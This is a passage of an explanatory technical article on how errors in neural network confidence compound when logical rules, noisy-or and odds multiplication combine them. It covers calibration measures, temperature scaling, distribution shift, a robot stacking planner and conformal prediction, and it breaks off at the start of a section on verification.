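# How errors in neural confidence compound when rules and logic combine them

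## How rules combine probabilities, and what calibration means

Many computer systems reach their conclusions in two stages. First, a neural network reads raw input, such as a camera image or a passage of text, and attaches a probability to whatever it recognises. Then a second component, which may be a hand-written rule, a logic program, a vote among several models, or a formula that merges sensor readings, uses those probabilities to derive a conclusion with its own probability. Engineers like this arrangement because networks can handle raw images, and people can read, check and change rules. But the arithmetic can make the final probability badly wrong even when every input probability is sound, and when the inputs are slightly off, the rule can make the error larger.

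A car has a forward-facing camera and two networks. One gives a probability of 0.9 that the traffic light ahead is red, the other a probability of 0.2 that a pedestrian is in the road, and a rule makes the car brake if either is the case. The rule doesn't make the car brake if the light is not red (probability 0.1) and no pedestrian is in the road (probability 0.8). Multiplying these gives 0.08, so the rule yields "brake" with probability 0.92. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 0.9 and 0.2, from a single network, to introduce the neurosymbolic predictor, a system in which networks assign probabilities to symbols and a logical program derives the answer from them. It calls "red light" and "pedestrian" concepts, meaning symbols that a network reads off the input and the rules then use.

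That multiplication already contains an assumption, and so does reading the 0.9 as a probability in the first place.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it attaches to its own output. The pedestrian network above, for instance, outputs "no pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.8. A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. With Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

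P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is overconfident if it states higher probabilities than its hit rate supports. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a variant of calibration for yes-or-no questions that suits rules better. It compares the predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases in which the answer is yes. The braking rule needs the 0.2 probability that a pedestrian is present, not the 0.8 probability that none is. Calibration in this second sense requires a pedestrian to be present in a fifth of the scenes that get a 0.2.

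Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more broadly, calling predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Predictions can meet this condition without identifying which events will occur. Höltgen then proves that if the predictions are calibrated within each group of outcomes that matter equally, choosing the option with the highest expected utility brings the highest total utility. For a braking rule, missing a pedestrian is far worse than stopping needlessly, so calibration over all objects on the road is not enough if the predictions for pedestrians are miscalibrated.

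A calibrated score can still be uninformative. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one in which an event happens 90% of the time and one in which it happens 10% of the time. A score that is always 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them.

Since a network hardly ever outputs exactly the same confidence twice, nobody can check the definition directly. The standard measure, the expected calibration error or ECE, therefore sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

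ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of outputs, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are correct and confₘ their average confidence. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 outputs:

| Confidence bin | Outputs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
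| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.062, or about six percentage points. This detector is overconfident in all three bins, but the ECE alone would not show this because it takes absolute values. If the middle bin had been right 86% of the time instead of 74%, the ECE would still be 0.062. The missing sign matters when the scores are used in a rule, because the effect on the conclusion depends on whether the scores are too high or too low.

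Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the outputs in the middle bin have confidence 0.75 and are right 85% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.85 and are right 75% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.80, so the measured gap is zero, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out. The number of bins also affects the result. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses it with ECESweep, a method that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next. ECE is therefore an estimate with its own errors, and small differences between two published values mean little if the bins differ.

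### Three ways to combine probabilities

When a rule joins its premises with "and", their probabilities are multiplied. If one network gives a probability of 0.8 that a person is standing at the kerb and another gives 0.8 that the person is about to step off it, the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This calculation requires the two events to be independent, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*.

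For "or" the corresponding formula is the noisy-or. The conclusion fails only if every one of its supports fails, so

P(conclusion) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The noisy-or formula combines two supports at 0.8 into 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. It comes from models of cause and effect. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) applies it to apple trees, whose late-season growth may come from late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn, with a base rate of 0.1 for all other causes. This use assumes that each cause has some probability of producing the effect alone, and that this probability does not change when other causes are present. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) proves that the noisy-or is exact for rules if they are mutually independent, which is a stronger condition than every pair of rules being independent.

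Often, though, several sources bear on one and the same hypothesis. Say a camera and a radar both signal a pedestrian. Then the natural currency is odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite, and the tool is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A detector that fires for 90% of pedestrians and for 10% of empty roads has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule says

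posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

With even prior odds, one such detector gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and two give 81 to 1, or 98.8%. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) uses this method to judge whether facts supplied by several data sources are true, and it also includes a ratio for each source that lacks the fact.

A network's confidence already includes the prior, so its odds equal the likelihood ratio only when the prior odds are even. Suppose pedestrians are present in a fifth of scenes, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and two calibrated networks both give a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Each has raised the odds from 1/4 to 9, a likelihood ratio of 36, so the correct combined odds are 1/4 × 36 × 36, or 324 to 1. Multiplying the two networks' odds directly gives 81 to 1, which is too low. For something present in four fifths of scenes, multiplying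 directly still gives 81 to 1, but the correct odds are about 20 to 1.

The product and the noisy-or are both special cases of a single procedure, weighted model counting. List every possible world, meaning every way of making the symbols true or false, give each world a probability, and add up those in which the conclusion holds. For the street scene there are four:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability of this world | Rule makes the car brake |
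|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | no |

The first three rows sum to 0.92, the noisy-or of 0.9 and 0.2. A rule that required a red light and a pedestrian together would count only the first row, and 0.18 is the product. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, work through a slightly richer formula, "happy only if coffee or a publication". It has three symbols and therefore eight worlds, of which one, happiness with neither coffee nor publication, violates the formula. In general, for a formula φ and symbols s with probabilities pₛ,

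The probability of a formula φ is the total probability of the worlds where φ holds: P(φ) = Σ over worlds where φ holds of Π over statements s of (pₛ if s is true in that world, 1 − pₛ if it is false), where pₛ is the probability assigned to s.

Odds multiplication is also a ratio of two such sums. With even priors, the worlds in which a pedestrian is present and both detectors fire have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and those in which the road is empty and both fire have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The probability of a pedestrian when both detectors fire is therefore 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.005), which is again 98.8%.

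The number of worlds doubles with every added symbol, so practical systems compile the sum into a more compact form. When a system computes the sum exactly, any error in the result comes from the probabilities of the worlds. De Smet and De Raedt note that DeepProbLog and NeurASP, two systems that run logic programs on network outputs, calculate those probabilities by multiplying the symbols' separate probabilities. Marra and colleagues object to treating this approach as universal. Other systems use joint distributions in which symbols depend on each other directly, and DeepProbLog can express dependence through shared causes if the programmer writes them in.

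### Two kinds of independence

People often confuse two independence assumptions. The product and the noisy-or require the premises to be independent of each other, so knowing whether the light is red doesn't help predict whether a pedestrian is there. Odds multiplication requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the truth, so once we know a pedestrian is present, knowing that the camera fired doesn't help predict whether the radar will.

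Pieces of evidence that are conditionally independent given the hypothesis are normally not independent overall. Suppose two pedestrian detectors are each 90% accurate, whether or not a pedestrian is present, and make their errors independently. If half of all scenes contain a pedestrian, each detector fires in half of them, so both would fire in 25% of scenes if they were independent overall. They both fire in 41%, because a pedestrian tends to set off both. *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013) states that conditional independence always produces a non-negative correlation between the pieces of evidence.

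The two formulas can give similar answers, which makes them easier to confuse. For two reports at 0.9, noisy-or gives 0.99 and multiplying the odds gives 0.988. At 0.3 the answers differ. If two separate grounds for braking each have a probability of 0.3, the probability that at least one holds is 0.51. But if two independent readings each give a probability of 0.3 that the same pedestrian is there, against an even prior, both are evidence against the pedestrian, and multiplying the odds gives 0.16. Applying noisy-or to repeated readings of one fact raises its probability even when each reading is evidence against it.

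A network's probabilities are conditional on its input, so the first assumption becomes independence given the image. If pedestrians mostly cross while cars face a red light, crossing pedestrians and red lights are correlated across the city, but multiplying their probabilities may still be accurate for any one clear photograph. The product can be wrong when the network remains uncertain about both concepts for a shared reason after processing the image. For example, low sun may wash out both the traffic light and the person beneath it.

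### Which way dependence pushes the result

Suppose two premises each hold in 80 of 100 scenes, so each fails in 20. If the failures always fall on the same 20 scenes, both premises hold in 80 and at least one holds in 80. If the failures never coincide, both hold in only 60 scenes, and at least one holds in all 100. Independence lies in between, with four shared failures, 64 scenes where both hold and 96 where at least one does. The separate probabilities alone therefore fix "and" no more closely than 0.6 to 0.8, and "or" no more closely than 0.8 to 1. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For premises with probabilities a and b,

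max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

The direction of the error depends on the covariance c of the two premises, which is positive when they tend to hold together. P(A and B) = ab + c, while P(A or B) = a + b − ab − c. If c is positive, the product ab is too low and the noisy-or a + b − ab is too high, so a system that ignores the dependence gives too little confidence to "A and B" and too much to "A or B". If c is negative, both errors reverse.

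*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 1980s; online edition 2013) compares the reasoning methods of its time with probability. Fuzzy logic and the medical expert system MYCIN, which used certainty factors, both take the minimum for "and", which amounts to assuming the strongest possible positive correlation between the premises. According to the paper, the possible error grows as the premises get closer to 0.5. If the correlation is unknown, the "and" of two premises at 0.95 can have a probability anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, while for two premises at 0.5 the range is 0 to 0.5. Longer rules also widen the range, so that ten premises at 0.95 give anything from 0.50 to 0.95, with a product of 0.60 if they are independent.

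A system can also report the bounds themselves. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) does so for Datalog, a rule language for databases. Its engine tracks the available information about the correlation between two expressions and uses it to compute a lower and an upper probability. If two inputs each have a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is between 0.49 and 0.64 if they are independent, and between 0.4 and 0.8 if their correlation is unknown. Even when correct, intervals this wide may be of little use for deciding whether a car should brake.

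Uncertain rules also determine only a range for the probability of their conclusions. *Lp* (2013), a paper on a logic for statistical information, recounts an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which P has probability 0.6 and "if P then Q" has probability 0.8. The conditional is false only when P holds without Q, so that case has probability 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for P and Q together. The rule doesn't constrain Q when P is false, so Q may hold in all of those cases or none, and its probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. A program that multiplies 0.6 by 0.8 returns 0.48, which is only one value in that range.

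When several sources support one hypothesis, ignoring the dependence between them usually causes errors when they agree. If the second 90% detector merely copies the first, it will agree whether or not a pedestrian is there. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 90% while the formula gives 98.8%. Anyone who relied on the formula would expect one false alarm in 82 and get one in ten. The formula's result is also too high when the copying is partial. If the second detector copies the first half the time and otherwise works independently, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.55, about 1.7, and the correct probability is 94%. In an example from *Fusing Data with Correlations*, four of five sources support a fact, but three of the four are correlated, so they add less to its probability than three independent sources would. When sources tend not to make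 the same error together, their agreement is stronger evidence than the formula assumes. If two detectors never give a false alarm at the same moment, a pedestrian is certain to be there when both fire.

### Calibrated parts, miscalibrated whole

Calibrating each network cannot guarantee a calibrated conclusion. Baral (2026) proves this in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* by comparing two situations in which the separate uncertainties are identical and only the dependence between the errors differs. A rule that receives just the separate uncertainties must return the same answer in both situations, but the correct answers differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

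Baral then measured the cost in a simulated robot whose path an obstacle crosses. One module estimates the obstacle's position, with a standard error of 0.30 metres, another its velocity, with 0.20 metres per second, and the planner needs the position three seconds ahead. With correlation ρ between the two errors, the variance of that forecast is

0.30² + 3² × 0.20² + 2 × 3 × ρ × 0.30 × 0.20.

Both modules stayed calibrated throughout. When the planner assumed a correlation of ρ = 0 but the true value was +0.9, its 95% intervals contained the obstacle only 86.46% of the time, and the robot collided 39.7 times per 10,000 trials, against 8.7 for a planner that knew the correlation. When the true correlation was −0.9, the intervals contained the obstacle 99.98% of the time. The robot collided only 1.7 times per 10,000 trials, but it stood still for 10.89 time steps per trial instead of 6.74.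 The planner that knew the correlation collided 164 times because it moved whenever the predicted risk was below 5%, so the miscalibrated planner looks better if only collisions are counted. Estimating the correlation from 1,000 joint samples brought coverage back to about 95% in both settings. The simulation has only two modules and bell-shaped errors, so the size of the effect on a real robot is an open question, though the proof does not depend on it.

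Dependence is only part of the problem, because calibration is always relative to some set of cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado construct two scores that each take the values 0.25 and 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both scores are 0.25, always happens when both are 0.75, and happens half the time when they differ. Each score is perfectly calibrated on its own, but their average is not, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25. A first score of 0.25 matches the event's frequency across all the cases that receive it, but not in the half where the second score is also 0.25. A rule that combines two scores always operates within such subsets, and testing each network separately does not check calibration there.

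Besides ignored dependence, wrong confidences in individual inputs also cause errors in a derived probability, and the form of the rule determines how much they matter. If a system assigns 0.95 to each of ten premises that are true 90% of the time, their product is 0.60 instead of the correct 0.35, so a 5-point gap grows to 25 points. If it assigns 0.8 to each of two supports that hold 70% of the time, a noisy-or gives 0.96 instead of 0.91, which halves the gap. Overconfident inputs can even produce an underconfident conclusion. Suppose the networks assign 0.1 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, so that braking gets 0.28. If the second network is overconfident in "no pedestrian" and people are present in 30% of such scenes, the correct figure is 0.37. Temperature scaling, a common repair that fits a single number per network, addresses errors in individual confidences but not the dependence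 between networks.

The symbols may also have the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a network that learns to read digits from triples of images, guided only by the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule every time by reading each image as 0. The conclusion "the sum is correct" then rightly gets a high probability even though the digit readings are meaningless, so checking only the final answers would not reveal the problem.

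Finally, the rule itself can be false or incomplete. The braking rule covers red lights and pedestrians but omits cyclists. Even if the networks were perfect and the dependence were modelled perfectly, 0.92 would be the exact probability of "red light or pedestrian", and the rule would still not make the car brake for a cyclist.

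## Calibrating each network, and a robot planner that relies on it

A neural network that sorts images into classes gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Training pushes the network to put a high probability on the right label, but it does not guarantee that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct nine times out of ten.

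### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared the confidence and accuracy of two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One was LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, and the other was a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

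Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors in these experiments, as did networks trained with batch normalisation or a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism but do not claim to have proved it. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right label. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence. During part of one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, which means the network was classifying better as its probabilities got worse.

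Their repair, temperature scaling, works as follows:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not see in training, and record the logits z.
3. Find the single number T, the temperature, for which softmax(z / T) gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on those examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by the same T.

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.94. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.74. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's labels and accuracy stay the same. The search for T takes a fraction of a second.

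| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (text) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did no better on the images. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters instead of one, overfitted the held-out examples and left the 110-layer ResNet with an ECE of 25.49%, higher than with no correction.

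The method has two requirements that matter for systems with rules. It needs labelled examples of whatever the network outputs, which may not exist when a network learns its concepts only through the rules. The examples used to fit T must also come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive later.

### When the data change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that second requirement fails. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, including blur, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened with every method they used. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low for mild distortions, but the ECE rose sharply for strong ones. T corrects for the network's overconfidence on clean images, so it corrects too little on blurred ones, where the overconfidence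 is greater.

In one test, temperature scaling made predictions worse. Ovadia and colleagues took a model that predicts clicks on advertisements and replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones. Under this shift, the temperature-scaled model had a worse Brier score than the unscaled model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

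The most robust method overall was an ensemble, for which Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. Five copies gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help as much, so the benefit did not come from size alone. Ensembles also degraded under strong distortion, but less than the other methods.

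Later measurements on images are mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared current vision models with older ones on several altered versions of ImageNet. The older models became markedly overconfident, as expected. The newer ones moved only slightly towards overconfidence, and their ECE was lower on ImageNet-V2, a freshly collected test set, than on the original test images. This drop suggests that the newer models were underconfident to begin with. If so, a rule that joins their outputs with "and" would give its conclusion too little confidence, the reverse of the usual error.

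Two papers from 2026 show that newer networks can still be badly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines foundation models for satellite images, which are large networks pretrained on a broad collection and then adapted to a task. Under heavy simulated cloud, the models pretrained on Earth observation data had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can lower its confidence on inputs unlike its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) took networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same classes. Without correction, the ECE exceeded 55%. The paper's own method, designed for such shifts, often brought it below 15%, which is about the same as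 the 2017 ResNet's ECE before any correction.

### Language models that state a number

Language models often report their confidence by writing, for example, "90%" after an answer, and several systems that combine models with rules treat that number as a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, July 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and things nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than a random guesser whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right. With four options, that guesser would always state 25% and score 0.19.

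*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that stated its overall accuracy after every answer would be calibrated but uninformative. If a rule used these confidence values, every conclusion of the same form would get the same probability. The Brier score penalises such uniform confidence because it compares the confidence in each answer with whether that answer was correct.

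The models' activations may contain better information about their accuracy than the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear measurement of a model's activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. The direction that represents this estimate is almost perpendicular to the direction that varies with the stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A procedure that reads the internal estimate and steers the stated confidence towards it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Users of a closed model cannot apply the procedure because it requires access to the activations. It also treats one model at a time, so it does not show whether several models make the same mistakes.

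### How one network's error travels through a rule

Suppose a rule needs five independent premises, and the networks assign 0.95 confidence to each but are right only 85% of the time. The rule then yields 0.95⁵ = 0.77, while the true probability is 0.85⁵ = 0.44. Calibrating the networks shrinks this gap but doesn't close it. If temperature scaling left each premise overconfident by 1.26 percentage points, the ECE that remained for the 110-layer ResNet, premises at 0.95 confidence would still yield 0.77, while the true probability would be 0.72.

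When several sources report on the same hypothesis, the errors in their odds multiply. If three independent sources agree, each with a stated confidence of 0.9 but a true hit rate of 80%, and the prior odds are even, the formula multiplies 9 × 9 × 9 and gives odds of 729 to 1. The correct odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. Anyone relying on the formula would expect one error in 730 such cases but get one in 65, about eleven times as many. If two sources say yes and one says no, the formula gives odds of 9 to 1 and the correct odds are 4 to 1, so the error is no larger than for a single source. The overstatement is worst when all the sources agree, which is also when a system is most likely to act without a further check.

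In this example, temperature scaling corrects the whole calculation. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the logarithm of the odds by T, and T = 1.585 turns odds of 9 into 4. Because the logarithms add, the same T turns the combined odds of 729 into 64. This works only because the sources are independent given the truth.

For rules in general, a short derivation shows which inputs matter most. Take a conclusion C that depends on several independent facts, of which fact i has probability pᵢ. Either fact i is true or it is false, so

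P(C) = pᵢ × P(C if i is true) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(C if i is false).

Neither of the two conditional probabilities depends on pᵢ, because the other facts are independent of fact i. P(C) is therefore a straight line in pᵢ, and its slope is

influence of fact i = P(C if i is true) − P(C if i is false).

An error of 0.1 in pᵢ shifts the conclusion's probability by 0.1 times the influence of pᵢ. Suppose a rule makes a car brake for a red light or a pedestrian, and the networks give the light a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2. The light's influence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the pedestrian's is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Miscalibration of the pedestrian network hardly matters in this case, because the car will very likely brake for the light anyway. If the probability of a red light is 0.1, the pedestrian's influence rises to 0.9.

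In an "and", a premise's influence is the product of the other premises' probabilities, so the least probable premise has the most influence. In a noisy-or, a support's influence is the probability that all the other supports fail, so the strongest support has the most influence. The sign of the influence determines the direction of the error in the conclusion. If a fact has a negative influence, as an exception to a rule does, overestimating its probability makes the conclusion's probability too low.

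The formula is exact when only one input is wrong. When several are wrong, each error changes the influence of the other inputs. For the five premises at 0.95, each influence is 0.95⁴ = 0.81, so adding the effects of five errors of 0.1 gives a drop of 0.41, but the actual drop is 0.33.

A driving example shows how uneven the influences can be. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, use one network that looks for red lights and cars in front, and another that chooses between accelerating and braking. Their rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. With probabilities of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front and 0.3 for accelerating, the choice obeys the rules with probability

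0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.724.

The influence of the red light is −0.06, that of the car in front −0.12 and that of accelerating −0.92, so an engineer with few labelled examples should use them to calibrate the network that chooses the action. The calculation treats accelerating and braking as a single choice whose probabilities sum to 1. A program that treated them as two independent facts would assign some probability to doing both or neither, and would return 0.50 for the same inputs.

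### A robot planner that acts on confidence

Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built a system in which a wrong confidence leads to a wrong action. A simulated robot arm has to stack household objects on a table. A network turns the camera image into predicates, statements such as "A is on B", "A is left of B" or "B is clear", and assigns each a probability. A symbolic planner then uses these predicates to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

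The system uses two kinds of threshold. One turns scores into labels, and Wu and Yu chose it separately for each relation on held-out scenes, settling on 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for "left of", "close to" and "clear". The other, normally 0.7, is for planning. The planner treats a predicate above 0.7 as true and one below 0.3 as false. If a predicate in between matters for the plan, the robot first gathers information by moving the camera closer or pushing an obstacle aside, then runs the network on the scene again.

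Wu and Yu tried five planning thresholds on three stacking tasks, with 50 trials per task:

| Planning threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 82.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Information-gathering actions per trial | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

With a threshold below 0.7, the robot acts on doubtful readings, and above 0.7 the drawbacks of extra looks outweigh the benefits. Without any information gathering, it completed 86.0% of the tasks. On a second set of scenes that were harder to read, the best threshold was 0.6, so the right value depends on the data.

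The thresholds are meaningful only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Over about 10,000 predicates, Wu and Yu report an ECE of 0.073, a gap of 0.142 in the worst confidence bin, and a Brier score of 0.089. In their sample scenes, roughly a fifth of all predicates are true, so a network that always output 0.2 would have an ECE near zero but a Brier score of about 0.16. Their network's lower Brier score shows that it separates true predicates from false ones.

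These figures pool all the relations, but the one needed for stacking, "on", is rare. It accounts for 1,923 of the 426,222 cases in the results by relation. Of the "on" relations that the network reported, 48% were real. If the scores were calibrated, relations reported above a threshold of 0.5 would be real more than half the time, so the "on" scores were overconfident, whatever the pooled ECE. Höltgen's condition for good decisions, calibration within each group of outcomes that matter equally, therefore fails for the relation that the robot needs for stacking.

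A threshold on single predicates also doesn't ensure that the whole plan is reliable. If a plan relies on three predicates, each just above 0.7, the chance that all three are right is about 0.7³ = 0.34 when their errors are independent. Wu and Yu give the general formula for the uncertainty, one minus the product of the separate probabilities of being right, and call the independent case an upper bound. That holds when errors tend to coincide, but when they tend not to, the chance of at least one error among the three can reach 0.9, compared with 0.66 for independent errors. To model the dependence, the system links predicates that exclude or imply each other, so that a high probability of "A is on B" lowers the probability of "B is clear".

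The paper's main theoretical claim is a link between calibration and a planning guarantee. Let U₀ be the initial uncertainty, α the fraction of it that each look removes, τ the planning threshold and ε a limit on the ECE. After k looks the uncertainty is U₀(1 − α)ᵏ, and the theorem states that it falls below 1 − τ + ε within

k* = ⌈ log((1 − τ + ε) / U₀) / log(1 − α) ⌉

looks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Wu and Yu conclude that poor calibration requires more looks. Their formula implies the opposite, because ε raises the level of uncertainty at which the process may stop. With τ = 0.7, α = 0.3 and U₀ = 0.5, a perfectly calibrated network needs two looks. At the measured ECE of 0.073 the formula gives one, although the paper reports two, and at an ECE of 0.2 it gives none. The proof itself uses the target 1 − τ and contains no calibration term.

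A planner that wanted to protect itself against miscalibration would have to subtract ε from the target. In the same example it would then need three looks for an error of 0.073, and four for the 0.142 of the worst bin. Even this version would rest on several assumptions:

- Each look removes the same share of the uncertainty. Wu and Yu checked this over 20 episodes and found an average of 0.287, with a slight decline from one look to the next.
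- The network's stated uncertainty follows its real error rate. The theorem concerns only the stated figure, which can fall while the network repeats the same misreading from closer up.
- The ECE limits the error of every predicate. It is an average, and individual predicates can be much further off.
- The network flags its own mistakes. A wrong predicate with a probability of 0.95 triggers no further look.
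- The calibration measured in simulation carries over to real cameras. Wu and Yu name transparent and reflective objects among the things their simulation leaves out, and they have not tested the system on a physical robot.

The paper also derives a best threshold of 0.73 from fitted curves for success and planning time, and presents its closeness to 0.7 as support for the theory. But the derived expression is 1/b, which is 0.21 for the fitted b = 4.73. Maximising the ratio of the two fitted curves without the paper's approximation gives 0.37. Neither value is usable, because below 0.5 a predicate could count as true and false at once, so the evidence for 0.7 is the table of trials.

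### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated confidences. It returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) adapts it to networks whose outputs must obey a logical rule. Each answer is a labelling, which states whether each symbol is true. The procedure runs the network on held-out labelled examples and scores each as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true labelling. With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every labelling whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

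If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, the set contains the true labelling at least 90% of the time. This holds even for an overconfident network, because its errors raise the cutoff and so make the sets larger. Scoring whole labellings also avoids the compounding that affects separate guarantees. If each of five symbols had its own set with 95% coverage, all five sets would be right together about 77% of the time with independent errors, and possibly as little as 75% of the time otherwise.

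Suppose the network gives "A is on B" a probability of 0.6 and "B is clear" a probability of 0.7, and the cutoff admits labellings with a probability of at least 0.15. The two statements cannot both be true.

| A is on B | B is clear | Probability | In the set | After filtering by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.42 | yes | removed |
| no | yes | 0.28 | yes | kept |
| yes | no | 0.18 | yes | kept |
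| no | no | 0.12 | no | – |

The most probable labelling is the one the rule forbids. Ledaguenel and colleagues call removing it semantic filtering, and show that the guarantee still holds as long as every true labelling obeys the rule. If annotators sometimes called B clear when a small object lay on it, the filter would remove the true labelling in those scenes. Their other method, semantic conditioning, first divides the probabilities of the three possible labellings by their sum, 0.58, and computes the scores from the results. It suits networks trained in the same way, but it is practical only if the rule compiles into a compact circuit. The paper gives no measurements of how much either method shrinks the sets.

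The guarantee also covers conclusions, within limits. If a system brakes only when every labelling in the set calls for it, it will brake wrongly on at most 10% of all inputs. But if it rarely brakes, far more than 10% of its braking decisions may be wrong. The 10% limit is also an average over all inputs, so the sets can miss the true labelling much more often in some groups, such as night scenes. And the guarantee assumes that the source of data doesn't change, so heavy cloud can invalidate it, just as it does temperature scaling.

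### Small changes to the image

Verification checks only whether any small change to an input can overturn the conclusion. Manginas and colleagues take all images that differ from a given one by at most ε in each pixel and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability the rules produce.

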